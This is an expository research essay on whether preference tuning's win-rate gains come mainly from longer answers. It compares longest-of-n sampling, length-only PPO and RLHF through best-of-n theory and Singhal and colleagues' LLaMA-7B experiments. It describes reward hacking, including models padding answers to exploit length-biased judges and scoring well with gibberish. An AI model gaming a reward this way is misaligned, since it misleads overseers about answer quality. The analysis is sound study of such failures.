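# Whether Picking the Longest of Several Outputs Explains the Gains from Preference-Based Fine-Tuning of Language Models

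## Preference tuning, best-of-n sampling and the question of length

Preference-based fine-tuning trains a language model on judgements of which of two answers is better. Developers apply it after the model has learned to write fluent text and follow instructions, and it did much to turn text predictors into chat assistants. The tuned model usually wins more side-by-side comparisons than the model it started from, and its answers are usually longer.

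Preference tuning raises a model's win rate and lengthens its answers at the same time, which makes the higher win rate hard to interpret. In *AlpacaFarm*, a testbed for such training methods, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) print one model's answers to a question about the five most common causes of stress. Before preference tuning, the model names work, money, relationships, health and family in a single sentence. Afterwards, it writes a numbered list with an explanation under every item. The win rate rises if a judge picks the second answer, whether the judge is rewarding better advice or simply likes seeing more of it.

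If a preference for longer answers accounts for most of the gain from preference tuning, it should be possible to get that gain with far less work. One could ask the untuned model the same question several times and keep the longest answer, or train it on length alone. The implications of either shortcut working depend on what it replaces.

### From example answers to a reward

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, developers collect example answers to a range of prompts and adjust the model to make those answers more probable. The resulting SFT model can hold a conversation but has not been trained on preference data, and every comparison below starts from it.

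Developers next collect preference pairs by drawing two answers to a prompt x from the SFT model and asking a person which is better. Each reply provides one bit of information. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a model to answer questions using a text-based web browser. Their labelers could mark how well the references supported each claim and rate the answers on several criteria before giving an overall verdict. Each comparison took about ten minutes, but the team used only the overall verdict for training. Accuracy, coverage, tone or length may have swayed the labeler, but the training data contain only which answer won.

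A reward model turns such verdicts into scores. The usual recipe rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Every answer y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and the probability that answer y₁ beats answer y₂ is

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Only the difference between the scores matters. A lead of zero gives even chances, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The reward model itself is typically a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training minimises −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), averaged over all pairs, where y_w is the winner of a pair and y_l the loser.

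A hypothetical example shows how length can affect the reward. Suppose answers are either short or long, labelers choose the long one in 60% of mixed pairs, and the reward model can detect no other difference between them. The best-fitting scores then put long answers ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 points above short ones. These scores describe the labels correctly, but maximising them means always choosing a long answer over a short one, even though labelers chose the short one in 40% of mixed pairs.

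### Raising the reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train the SFT model to earn higher scores from the reward model, with a penalty for straying. They maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_SFT),

where π is the model in training and π_SFT the frozen SFT model. The second term is the KL divergence, the average of log[π(y | x)/π_SFT(y | x)] over the answers that π produces. It measures in nats how far the new model's distribution over answers has moved from the old one's, and β sets the price of moving. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the model from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those on which the reward model learned its scores. Far from that territory a high score means little: a model in *Fine-Tuning Language Models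 from Human Preferences* (2019), trained without the penalty, scored well with gibberish.

Most of the RLHF studies discussed below use proximal policy optimization (PPO) to maximise the reward model's score. The model writes a complete answer, and the reward model scores it. PPO then raises the probability of the tokens in answers that scored higher than expected and lowers it for those that scored lower, while limiting how far any single update can go. The cycle repeats over many thousands of answers.

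The objective also has an exact solution, which is useful for thinking even though PPO only approximates it:

π*(y | x) = π_SFT(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. In the example of short and long answers, take β = 0.1, twice the value Stiennon and colleagues used for their final models and so a stronger brake. The odds of a long answer go up by a factor of exp(0.405/0.1), or about 58. If the SFT model wrote long answers half the time, the tuned model writes them 98% of the time. Labelers liked the short answer better in four mixed pairs out of ten, and the tuned model has all but stopped producing short answers. Under a judge with the same 60% lean it beats the SFT model in about 55% of comparisons, and the whole of that gain is length.

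Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective by another road. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turn the exact solution around, so that it expresses the reward through the model: r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x)/π_SFT(y | x)] + β log Z(x). When they put this into the Bradley–Terry formula, the awkward term Z(x) cancels, because only differences in score count. What remains is a loss on the language model itself,

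−log σ(β log[π(y_w | x)/π_SFT(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x)/π_SFT(y_l | x)]),

which one can minimise directly on the preference pairs, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. DPO still fits the Bradley–Terry model to the labels, so a lean towards long answers in the labels has a way in here too.

This machinery is still standard. Lambert (2026) teaches the same reward model and the same penalty in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (current version November 2026). But Lambert describes preference tuning as now one of three main stages. It comes between supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program can check whether the answer to a mathematics problem, for example, is right. The question about length concerns the preference stage, where no such check exists. Comparing a finished 2026 assistant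 with the SFT model it was trained from cannot settle the question, because the comparison mixes the effects of both later stages.

### Win rates and judges

A win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers a model's answer to a reference answer, usually with ties counted as half. Readers need to know the reference to interpret it. Dubois and colleagues compare every model with Davinci003, an older OpenAI model, while Stiennon and colleagues compare theirs with summaries that people wrote. If the SFT model is the reference, a win rate of 50% means tuning produced no gain. With any other reference, the gain from tuning is the tuned model's win rate minus the SFT model's.

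The judge may be a person or an LLM judge, which is a language model that reads the prompt and two answers and picks one. LLM judges became popular because they are cheap. Dubois and colleagues assembled a pool of 13, using different models and differently worded instructions, to evaluate answers to 805 test prompts. They used the same pool, with some random noise added, to label training pairs. This design is sensible for a simulator, but if the pool favors long answers, that bias affects both the labels used to tune the model and the verdicts used to evaluate it. The same problem arises when human labelers also serve as judges. Some benchmarks therefore report a length-controlled win rate, a statistical estimate of what the result would have been if both answers had been equally long.

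### Choosing answers instead of training

Best-of-n sampling gets higher-scoring answers from a model without changing its weights. It draws n answers y₁, …, y_n to a prompt x, scores each, and returns the one with the highest score s(x, y). The method adds computation only when the model is used, because the model must write n answers for every one the user sees. Nakano and colleagues used 4, 16 or 64 samples depending on model size, and Dubois and colleagues used up to 1,024.

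Nakano and colleagues call best-of-n sampling "rejection sampling", whereas Lambert uses that name for a training method in which developers fine-tune the model on the answers they selected. Unlike best-of-n as the term is used here, that method changes the model's weights. Best-of-n still moves the distribution of answers away from the SFT model's, and a simple formula in n bounds the KL divergence between the two.

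Best-of-n sampling with a reward model is a good control for RLHF because it uses the same scores without the reinforcement learning. As Rafailov and colleagues point out, this separates the quality of the reward model from the quality of the optimisation. Longest-of-n scores each answer by its number of tokens instead, so it needs no labels, reward model or further training. With n = 1, it is the same as sampling once from the SFT model.

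Length-only training is the corresponding control on the training side. Developers run the usual reinforcement learning but replace the reward model with a formula that depends on length alone. The formula need not favour length without limit. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, reward closeness to a target of L tokens:

R(y) = 1 − |len(y)/L − 1|.

An answer of exactly L tokens earns 1, and an answer half as long earns 0.5, whatever either of them contains.

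| | Score from a learned reward model | Score from length alone |
|---|---|---|
| Choose among the SFT model's answers | best-of-n | longest-of-n |
| Train the SFT model further | RLHF with PPO | length-only training |

The methods in the right-hand column use nothing from the labelers' judgments except, at most, a preference for longer outputs. If they perform as well as RLHF, the reward model may have contributed little beyond that preference.

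### Three claims about length

People who suspect that length explains the gains may mean any of three claims. All three concern the same SFT model, the same preference-tuned model trained from it, the same judge and the same set of prompts, and every win rate is measured against ordinary single answers from the SFT model.

- Selection claim: for some practicable n, longest-of-n from the SFT model matches the win rate of the preference-tuned model.
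- Training claim: a model trained from the same SFT model with a length-only reward matches that win rate.
- Share claim: more than half of the tuned model's gain, meaning its win rate minus 50%, disappears when the judge compares answers of equal length.

Suppose the tuned model wins 60% of comparisons. The selection claim holds if longest-of-n also wins about 60%, and the training claim holds if the length-only model wins about 60%. The share claim holds if the tuned model wins less than 55% at equal length.

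None of these claims implies another. Longest-of-n can fail where length-only training succeeds, because the longest of several samples is often one in which the model repeated itself, drifted off the subject or failed to stop. Training can avoid such answers. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty makes this possible, because degenerate text would be far from what the SFT model normally writes, and the model would have to lengthen its answers with description instead.

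The exact solution given earlier limits that explanation. If the reward depends only on length, two equally long answers to the same prompt get the same factor exp(R/β), so their relative odds stay the same as in the SFT model. At the exact optimum, length-only training therefore changes how long the answers are but not the mix of good and bad answers at each length. Longest-of-n doesn't change that mix either. Training could still have an advantage for two reasons. Training toward a target length can produce a moderate increase, while longest-of-n always selects the longest answer drawn. PPO also never reaches the exact optimum. It adjusts weights that all prompts share, and the model may learn a general habit along the way, such as adding an example.

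The opposite case is just as possible. If the length target is too high or the penalty too low, a length-only run can produce padding or fail to converge. Longest-of-n avoids these failures because the SFT model wrote every candidate without being optimized for length.

The share claim can be true even if both shortcuts fail. A tuned model might have learned only to add useful detail, in which case its advantage would vanish at equal length. Yet longest-of-n may return rambling and length-only training may produce padding, and a judge who dislikes both will not give either method a 60% win rate. The selection claim can also be true while the share claim is false. A tuned model might win 60% of comparisons because its facts are right, with answers hardly longer than before, while the judge also favours long answers enough to give longest-of-n the same 60%. Matching win rates therefore don't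 by themselves establish why the tuned model improved.

### What would count as evidence

The selection claim gains support if longest-of-n matches the tuned model on the same prompts and under the same judge. It is undermined if longest-of-n falls short at every practical n, including values at which the selected answers are as long as the tuned model's. A shortfall at one small n is weak evidence, particularly if the selected answers are still shorter than the tuned model's. Sampling temperature and length limits also matter. Dubois and colleagues drew their best-of-n candidates at a higher temperature than they used elsewhere, because more varied candidates give the scorer more to choose from. They also capped answers at 300 tokens, which in a longest-of-n test would limit even the longest answer.

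The training claim gains support if the length-only model ties with the tuned model after a comparable amount of training, and loses support if the tuned model clearly wins even though the length-only model's outputs are similar in length. A run that collapses or never gets near its target is not evidence either way.

The test of the share claim is the win rate when lengths are equal. A figure near 50% supports the claim, and a figure that keeps most of the original gain refutes it. The comparison needs enough prompts on which the two models write similar amounts. A more serious problem is that controlling for length also removes the effect of whatever the extra words contained. Nakano and colleagues told their labelers to count additional helpful information in an answer's favour, so some of the longer answers in their data deserved to win. Even a true share claim would therefore not prove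 verbosity bias, which is a preference for a longer answer that its content does not justify.

All three tests share a statistical weakness. "Matches" means only that the test found no difference, and small experiments can easily miss a real one. On 500 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. When the whole gain from tuning is eight or ten points, a shortcut that "matches" it could still be missing a good part of that gain.

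### How the suspicion arose

Researchers have worried about length since the early days of preference tuning. Stiennon and colleagues, who trained models to summarise Reddit posts, tried to limit its effect by keeping only posts whose human-written summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long. Their models still learned to write longer summaries. The team warned that "length could account for much of our quality improvements" and added a check that adjusted for it. They also noted that the right length for a summary depends on how much the reader values coverage over concision.

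The next example is *WebGPT*, a paper on question answering. Singhal and colleagues list it among the works in which outputs grew longer after RLHF, although Nakano and colleagues devote their own discussion to truthfulness and the use of sources. In 2023, Dubois and colleagues asked explicitly whether the gains they measured came from better facts and reasoning or from differences of style. The major difference they found between the outputs was length, but they did not test how much of the gain length explained.

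Singhal and colleagues complained that earlier researchers had noticed the lengthening but "largely dismissed it as an artifact of PPO". They then ran the first direct test, starting from SFT versions of LLaMA-7B, a small open model from Meta. They used three sets of preferences: the human comparisons from *WebGPT*, pairs of technical answers ranked by upvotes on Stack Exchange, and machine-generated dialogues. For each set, they compared ordinary PPO with the longest of eight samples and with PPO on the length-only reward, using the LLM judges from *AlpacaFarm* on 500 prompts. Length-only training came within two points of ordinary PPO's win rate in all three settings, while longest-of-8 did so only on the Stack Exchange questions.

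## What selecting among samples can achieve in theory

Singhal and colleagues drew eight answers per prompt for their longest-of-n test. Choosing the best of eight gives a fixed improvement on the score used to choose, almost regardless of the model or the score. How much of that improvement a judge notices depends on how closely the score matches the judge's preferences, and length may match them only loosely.

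### The best of n against one fresh answer

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the SFT model and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose we compare it with one more answer from the same model. All n + 1 answers come from the same distribution, so each has a 1/(n + 1) chance of scoring highest. The extra answer wins only if it scores highest, so best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1) when judged by the score used for selection. That is 50% for n = 1, 89% for n = 8 and 98% for n = 64. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that ties between scores can only lower this figure.

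If a judge ranks answers by a consistent standard, the best possible choice among n answers is the judge's own favourite, which beats the SFT model in n/(n + 1) of comparisons. No method of selecting from eight answers could therefore match a tuned model that beat the SFT model in more than 89% of comparisons.

The rest of the theory is easier with ranks than with raw scores. An answer's rank u is the share of the SFT model's answers that score below it, so the rank of a single draw is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The best of n draws ranks below u only if all n draws do, which happens with probability uⁿ. Its density at rank u is therefore n·u^(n−1), which is also how many times as often best-of-n returns an answer of that rank as the SFT model does. The maximum of this ratio is n, at the top rank.

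### How far selection moves the distribution

Averaging the logarithm of that density over the answers that best-of-n returns gives the KL divergence from the SFT model:

KL = log n + (n − 1) · E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n,

because log u averages −1/n when the density is n·u^(n−1). For n = 8 this gives 2.079 − 0.875, or about 1.20 nats. For n = 64 it gives 3.17.

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is only an upper bound, though earlier researchers, including Stiennon and colleagues and Nakano and colleagues, had treated it as exact. The calculation above assumes that no single answer has a noticeable probability of its own. To drop that assumption, we can place all possible answers along a line from 0 to 1, from lowest score to highest, each taking up a stretch as wide as its probability. Sampling from the SFT model is then like dropping a point on the line at random and taking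 the answer it lands on. Best-of-n drops n points and takes the answer where the rightmost one lands. The formula gives the KL divergence between the distributions of these two points' positions, but different positions in the same stretch give the same answer. Merging outcomes can never increase a KL divergence, so the divergence between the distributions of answers is at most what the formula gives. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, completes the proof this way, with exponential variables in place of points on a line, while Beirami and colleagues prove the bound directly.

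The formula can greatly overstate the divergence. Beirami and colleagues consider a model with two possible answers, one good and one bad, each with probability one half. Best-of-8 returns the bad one with probability 1/256, and its true divergence is 0.67 nats, but the formula gives 1.20. As n grows, the true value never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula's value rises without limit. The win rate also levels off at 75%, because half of the fresh answers are the good one and tie.

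The formula is much more reliable for long answers. If no single answer has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With n = 8 and δ at one in 100,000, that is about 0.001 nats. For prompts with one obvious reply, such as "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found the formula loose at around 20 samples with Gemma 9B, a small open model from Google. They found similar results when they scored answers by shortness, the reverse of longest-of-n.

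Selecting by length also produces ties, since many different answers have the same number of tokens. Mroueh's version of the proof allows for ties, provided that selection doesn't change the relative probabilities of answers with equal scores. Longest-of-n meets this condition if it breaks ties at random, so the limit of 1.20 nats also holds for longest-of-8.

### Selection beside the RLHF optimum

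The exact solution of the RLHF objective multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β), up to a constant, where r is the reward and β is the penalty strength. Best-of-n multiplies it by n·u^(n−1), where u is the fraction of the original model's answers that score lower. This equals n·exp((n − 1) log u), so best-of-n is the RLHF optimum for a reward of log u and a penalty of β = 1/(n − 1). *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) presents this as an equivalence that holds after a particular order-preserving change of the reward. The methods differ in that RLHF responds to the size of reward differences, while best-of-n responds only to how answers rank.

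*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) establishes when the two methods agree exactly without any change to the reward, for outputs produced in a single step. The reward must have a maximum, and the probability of falling short of it by more than a given amount must decrease exponentially as that amount grows. Few real rewards will meet these conditions, so in practice what matters is how closely the two methods agree.

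Suppose the rewards of the SFT model's answers follow a normal distribution. The RLHF optimum then shifts the distribution upwards without changing its width, and a shift of d standard deviations produces a divergence of d²/2 nats. A divergence of 1.20 nats therefore allows a gain of √(2 × 1.204), or 1.55 standard deviations. Mroueh shows that no method can gain more at that divergence if the reward's tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. Best-of-8 gains 1.42 standard deviations (derived in the next subsection), which is 92% of the maximum. Its win rate is higher than the RLHF optimum's, at 89% against 86%, because a win rate counts only which answer has the higher reward, not by how much.

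Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove a more general result for long outputs. They assume that each of m tokens is drawn independently from one fixed distribution and that the reward is a sum over tokens. If n = exp(mδ), where δ is the permitted divergence per token, then the divergence between best-of-n and the RLHF optimum, divided by m, goes to zero as m grows. Real language models do not draw tokens independently, but Balasundaram and Rameshwar showed in October 2026 that the result still holds when each token may depend on a limited window of earlier ones and the reward adds up over neighbouring positions.

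I would not rely on these theorems for practical values of n. At 0.1 nats per token and 300 tokens, exp(mδ) is about ten trillion samples. Even if the divergence per token approaches zero, the total over a long answer can still be large. Yang and colleagues provide more useful evidence by checking numerically with randomly generated distributions and rewards. With more than 1,000 possible outputs, the two methods differed by at most 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000.

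Both theorems also fix the number of tokens in advance, so every answer is equally long and would get the same reward for length. The theorems therefore do not cover longest-of-n, but they help to explain why best-of-n with a reward model performs about as well as RLHF with that reward model at equal divergence.

### A worked example with length as the score

The following illustrative calculation assumes that, among the SFT model's answers to one prompt, length and reward follow a joint normal distribution. Both are measured in standard deviations from their averages.

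The longest of eight answers has the length of the largest of eight independent normal draws, which averages

∫ z · 8 φ(z) Φ(z)⁷ dz ≈ 1.42,

where φ is the normal density and Φ(z) the probability of a draw below z. This is the rank density from before, 8u⁷, with u = Φ(z). So the selected answer is on average 1.42 standard deviations longer than usual.

If reward correlates with length at ρ, then reward = ρ × length + a remainder unrelated to length, with reward and length measured in standard deviations. Choosing by length leaves the remainder at its average of zero, so choosing the longest of 8 outputs raises expected reward by 1.42ρ standard deviations. In published experiments, reward model scores correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67. At those correlations, choosing the longest of 8 would raise expected reward by 1.02, 0.78 and 0.95 standard deviations, which is 72%, 55% and 67%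 of the gain from choosing the output with the highest reward.

Now let a judge choose between the selected answer and a fresh one, always taking the answer with the higher score by the judge's own standard. If that score correlates with length at ρ, the selected answer leads by 1.42ρ on average. The variance of the lead has three parts: 1 from the fresh answer, 1 − ρ² from the remainder in the selected answer, and 0.37ρ² from the length of the selected answer, since the largest of eight draws has a variance of 0.37. The win rate is then close to

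Φ(1.42ρ / √(2 − 0.63ρ²)).

For ρ = 0.1 this is Φ(0.142/1.412) = Φ(0.101), or 54%. For ρ = 0.3 it is Φ(0.427/1.394) = Φ(0.306), or 62%.

| Correlation of the score with length | Average gain of longest-of-8, in standard deviations | Win rate of longest-of-8 by that score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 0.43 | 62% |
| 0.55 | 0.78 | 72% |
| 0.67 | 0.95 | 77% |
| 0.72 | 1.02 | 79% |
| 1.00 | 1.42 | 89% |

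Even a judge's weak preference for length therefore lets longest-of-n produce a surprisingly large gain. But the correlation between length and score has to hold among answers to the *same* prompt. If long answers score higher only because the model does well on prompts that call for them, longest-of-n gains nothing. Random noise in the judge's verdicts has the same effect as a lower correlation.

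The weakest assumption is that the judge's score rises linearly with length, so that going from long to very long raises the score as much as going from short to medium. This is least plausible for the longest answers, which are the ones longest-of-n selects. Suppose the longest tenth of the SFT model's answers are the ones in which it repeated itself or failed to stop. A single draw returns such an answer 10% of the time. Longest-of-n returns one 34% of the time with four samples, 57% with eight, and 81% with 16.

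### Errors in the score

Length is an extreme case of an imperfect score, and theoretical work from 2025 and 2026 analyzes best-of-n under such scores. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) measure a score's error as ε², the mean squared difference between the score and true quality over the SFT model's answers. Best-of-n can make any answer up to n times as probable as it was under the SFT model, including those with the largest scoring errors. The average error among selected answers can therefore grow to √(n·ε²). On a quality scale from 0 to 1, if ε is 0.1, the average error can reach 0.28 at n = 8 and 0.8 at n = 64.

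A second term in their bound shrinks as n grows, roughly as C/n, where C measures how poorly the SFT model covers the good answers. C is large if the model one hopes to match often writes things that the SFT model rarely does. The sum of the two terms is smallest at a finite n, proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3) up to logarithmic factors. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss itself, and not only the bound, keeps growing with n.

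Their measure is average quality. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that in open-ended tasks people observe only which answer wins a comparison, not a numerical quality. They redefine the error as the share of pairs of SFT answers on which the score and the true preference disagree. Under that definition, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible guarantee for any method that only samples and scores answers, although too large an n still does harm.

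This defence of best-of-n gives little support to selecting by length. Under the normal assumption, length and a judge with correlation ρ disagree on a fraction arccos(ρ)/π of pairs, which is 24% at ρ = 0.72 and 40% at ρ = 0.3. The error term in the bound is roughly n times this fraction, so it exceeds 1 at n = 8. Since a loss in win rate cannot exceed 1, the bound guarantees nothing for a score as crude as length. Longest-of-n may still work, depending on the particular judge and SFT model.

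In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) describe four ways true quality can change as n rises: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the overestimate behind the declines a "winner's curse", after auctions in which the highest bidder has usually overvalued the prize. Their theorem allows at most one turning point. As far as I can see, that needs an extra condition, because if quality rose and fell several times as the score increased, it could do the same under best-of-n as n increased. For length, I would guess there is a single peak, since judges plausibly like more detail up to a point and then tire of it. A longest-of-n experiment at only one n can't show which side of the peak it is on.

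Gentler forms of selection reduce the risk. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) study a soft version that picks among the n answers at random, with higher-scored answers more likely, and find that the softening helps most when the score is poor. (*Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) gives a much tighter estimate of this version's KL divergence than their bound does.) Sriraman and Block propose returning a random answer from the top fraction 1/M of a large sample, so that extra samples no longer push the choice further into the tail. With length as the score, one could draw 64 answers and return any of the eight longest. Either variant would favour longer answers without always choosing the longest, much as length-only training uses a target length.

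### Limits set by the SFT model

Best-of-n returns only text that the SFT model generated. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that training doesn't usually make entirely new answers possible either, since a language model normally gives every finite sequence of tokens some probability, however small. The two methods differ in which answers they can produce often enough to be useful. If one SFT answer in 1,000 to some prompt is correct, eight draws contain a correct one 0.8% of the time, and no score can raise that figure. Training can make the same answer common, and the change carries over to later prompts.

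The number of samples best-of-n needs rises steeply with the size of the gain. If rewards are normally distributed, a training run that moved 10 nats from the SFT model could raise reward by up to √20, or about 4.5, standard deviations. Best-of-n would need roughly 150,000 samples per prompt to match that.

Length has the same problem. Suppose SFT answers to a prompt average 100 tokens with a standard deviation of 30. The longest of eight averages 143 tokens. If the tuned model writes 200, longest-of-n needs well over 1,000 samples to match it, and the answers it selects are then among the most unusual the SFT model produces. Training can make 200 tokens the typical length.

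Training is not always better than selection. Both the trained model and the reward model used for selection have to learn from limited data. In *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn*, Seamus, Raman and colleagues compare the two methods on a toy task, generating bit strings. They find that if the learner can represent the right solution, fine-tuning on good examples beats best-of-n with a learned reward model, because its error depends more favorably on response length.

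### What to expect of the selection claim

The worked example turns the selection claim into a threshold. For longest-of-8 to match a tuned model, the judge's score has to correlate with length, among SFT answers to the same prompt, at about the following levels:

| Tuned model's win rate against the SFT model | Correlation with length that longest-of-8 needs |
|---|---|
| 55% | 0.12 |
| 60% | 0.25 |
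| 70% | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.76 |
| above 89% | impossible |

Picking the longest sample can thus match small gains from tuning much more easily than large ones. Even large increases in the number of samples help only a little. For example, if a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.1 with length, the longest of 64 samples wins about 57% of comparisons, and the longest of 1,024 wins about 59%. Even these figures assume that the judge keeps favoring longer outputs, however long they get.

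The table uses the correlation between length and the judge's scores, and the correlation between length and a reward model's scores is not a substitute for it. By the same arithmetic, best-of-8 with a reward model should beat longest-of-8 whenever the reward model's scores correlate more strongly with the judge's scores than length does.

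## Experiments that keep the longest sample

Singhal and colleagues appear to be the only researchers who have run longest-of-n, length-only training and ordinary RLHF from the same SFT model and compared them all using the same judge. In two of their three settings, longest-of-8 did much worse than length-only training, even though its answers were longer.

### The test on LLaMA-7B

Of the three preference sets, *WebGPT* has 19,600 comparisons of answers averaging 169 tokens. The set from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, has 100,000 pairs averaging 236 tokens. The third, RLCD, has 40,000 pairs of machine-generated dialogue replies averaging 45 tokens. A model wrote both replies in each pair, one of them with an added instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs", and that reply is labeled as the worse one.

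Because they had only a few GPUs, the team trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small set of additional ones. Each PPO run lasted 150 to 200 steps, with 64 answers per step. They sampled the test answers at a temperature of 0.9 and a limit of 256 tokens. The judge was a panel of 12 simulated annotators from *AlpacaFarm*, built on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Davinci003.

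The table gives average lengths, and win rates against single answers from the SFT model.

| | *WebGPT* | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 100 tokens | 203 tokens | 59 tokens |
| Ordinary PPO | 230 tokens, 58% | 257 tokens, 58% | 94 tokens, 63% |
| Longest-of-8 | 141 tokens, 48% | 249 tokens, 57% | 117 tokens, 52% |
| Length-only PPO | 118 tokens, 56% | 252 tokens, 59% | 98 tokens, 64% |
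| Length-only PPO, no KL penalty | 167 tokens, 53% | 248 tokens, 58% | 163 tokens, 51% |

The selection claim holds on Stack Exchange but not in the other two settings, where longest-of-8 trails PPO by 10 and 11 points (more than three standard errors in each case) and its win rate is indistinguishable from 50%. Averaged over the three settings, PPO gains 9.7 points over the SFT model and longest-of-8 gains 2.3.

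On WebGPT, longest-of-8 may have understated the effect of length because its answers were shorter than PPO's, which averaged 230 tokens. A larger n would have closed some of that gap in length. On RLCD, the selected answers were already longer than PPO's and still won only 52% of comparisons, so insufficient length can't explain that result.

The 256-token limit probably contributed to longest-of-8's success on Stack Exchange. The SFT model's answers there were already long, and one of the eight usually reached or nearly reached the limit. PPO's answers averaged 257 tokens, which is the limit allowing for a one-token difference in counting, so many of them must break off unfinished. One PPO answer printed in the paper, on how men and women speak Korean, ends with "differentiate between dialect". The limit kept PPO from producing much longer answers than longest-of-8, and it may also have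 cut off rambling answers before they got worse. Without it, longest-of-8 might have performed less well in this setting too.

The results also show that length correlated much less with the judge's scores than with the reward models' scores. Under the normal assumption used in the earlier worked example, win rates of 48%, 57% and 52% imply correlations of about −0.05, 0.18 and 0.05 between length and the judge's score, among SFT answers to the same prompt. The correlations in that example, 0.55 to 0.72, came from the reward models trained in these settings. With those models as judges, longest-of-8 should have won at least 72% of comparisons, and an experimenter who looked only at reward would have concluded that picking the longest sample works very well.

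### What the length-only reward pays for

The length-only reward given earlier, 1 − |len/L − 1|, is highest at a target length L, which Singhal and colleagues set to 156 tokens for WebGPT, 120 for RLCD and 200 for Stack Exchange. On RLCD, an answer of 180 tokens therefore earned the same reward as one of 60. Because the good results came from rewarding a particular length, they do not show that a model would do well if every extra token earned more.

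Work on mathematics suggests what can happen when a length reward has no target. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added a term proportional to length to the usual reward for a correct answer. Answers grew much longer, and by step 54 the context limit was cutting off 52.9% of them. Accuracy fell sharply, even though this reward, unlike Singhal and colleagues', still rewarded correct answers.

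The limits on answer length during training make these results a little harder to interpret. Singhal and colleagues report a training limit of 156 tokens for *WebGPT*, the same as the target. If the length-only run used that limit, no answer in training could exceed the target, so longer answers always received a higher reward. In the Stack Exchange run, the target of 200 tokens was slightly below the SFT model's average, yet the trained model wrote 252. The paper gives the training limit for this setting as 216 tokens in one place and 256 in another. If 216 is right, an answer that never ended still received a reward of 0.92, so training did little to teach the model to stop, and at test time it kept writing up to the higher limit.

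### How well the training claim holds up

The training claim passes its test in all three settings, but the tests are not very precise. The difference between two such win rates has a standard error of about three points, and the whole gain on *WebGPT* is eight points. The paper also gives one figure per setting, with no spread over repeated training runs, and PPO results can vary with the random seed.

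When the judge compared them directly, length-only PPO won 48% of comparisons with ordinary PPO on both *WebGPT* and RLCD, which is consistent with a tie. On Stack Exchange it won 43%, a statistically significant loss. This is surprising because the two had done about equally well against the SFT model, with win rates of 59% and 58%. Under Bradley–Terry, which gives each model a single score that governs all its comparisons, those rates would imply a win rate of about 51% between them.

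Sampling error could account for some of that eight-point discrepancy, which is about two standard errors. The judge may also rely on length when one answer is longer and on other qualities when neither is. Both trained models wrote up to the length limit on Stack Exchange, so length could not distinguish their answers, and the judge preferred PPO's for other reasons. The training claim still holds, since it concerns win rates against the SFT model, but it would be wrong to conclude that the Stack Exchange reward model taught nothing beyond length. In a separate analysis of reward at fixed lengths, Singhal and colleagues also found that PPO learned the most besides writing more in this setting.

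On *WebGPT*, ordinary PPO's outputs were almost twice as long as those of length-only PPO, at 230 tokens against 118. In a direct comparison the judge preferred the longer outputs only 52% of the time, so most of the extra text did little to improve them.

### Fewer tokens, more wins

On WebGPT, length-only PPO added 18 tokens to the SFT model's average and won 56% of comparisons, while longest-of-8 added 41 tokens and won 48%. On RLCD, length-only PPO also won more often with shorter outputs, at 64% with an average of 98 tokens, compared with 52% and 117 tokens for longest-of-8. A judge who considered only length would have favored longest-of-8 both times. Chance could produce one such reversal, but it is unlikely to explain both, since the gaps in win rate are roughly 2.5 and 4 standard errors.

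The arithmetic supports only one part of Singhal and colleagues' explanation, that the KL penalty keeps out degenerate text such as unusual padding. If a model wrote only outputs from a set to which the SFT model gave a total probability of one in a billion, its KL divergence from the SFT model would be at least 20.7 nats. At their penalty strength of 0.04, the penalty would subtract at least 0.83 from its reward, most of the reward available.

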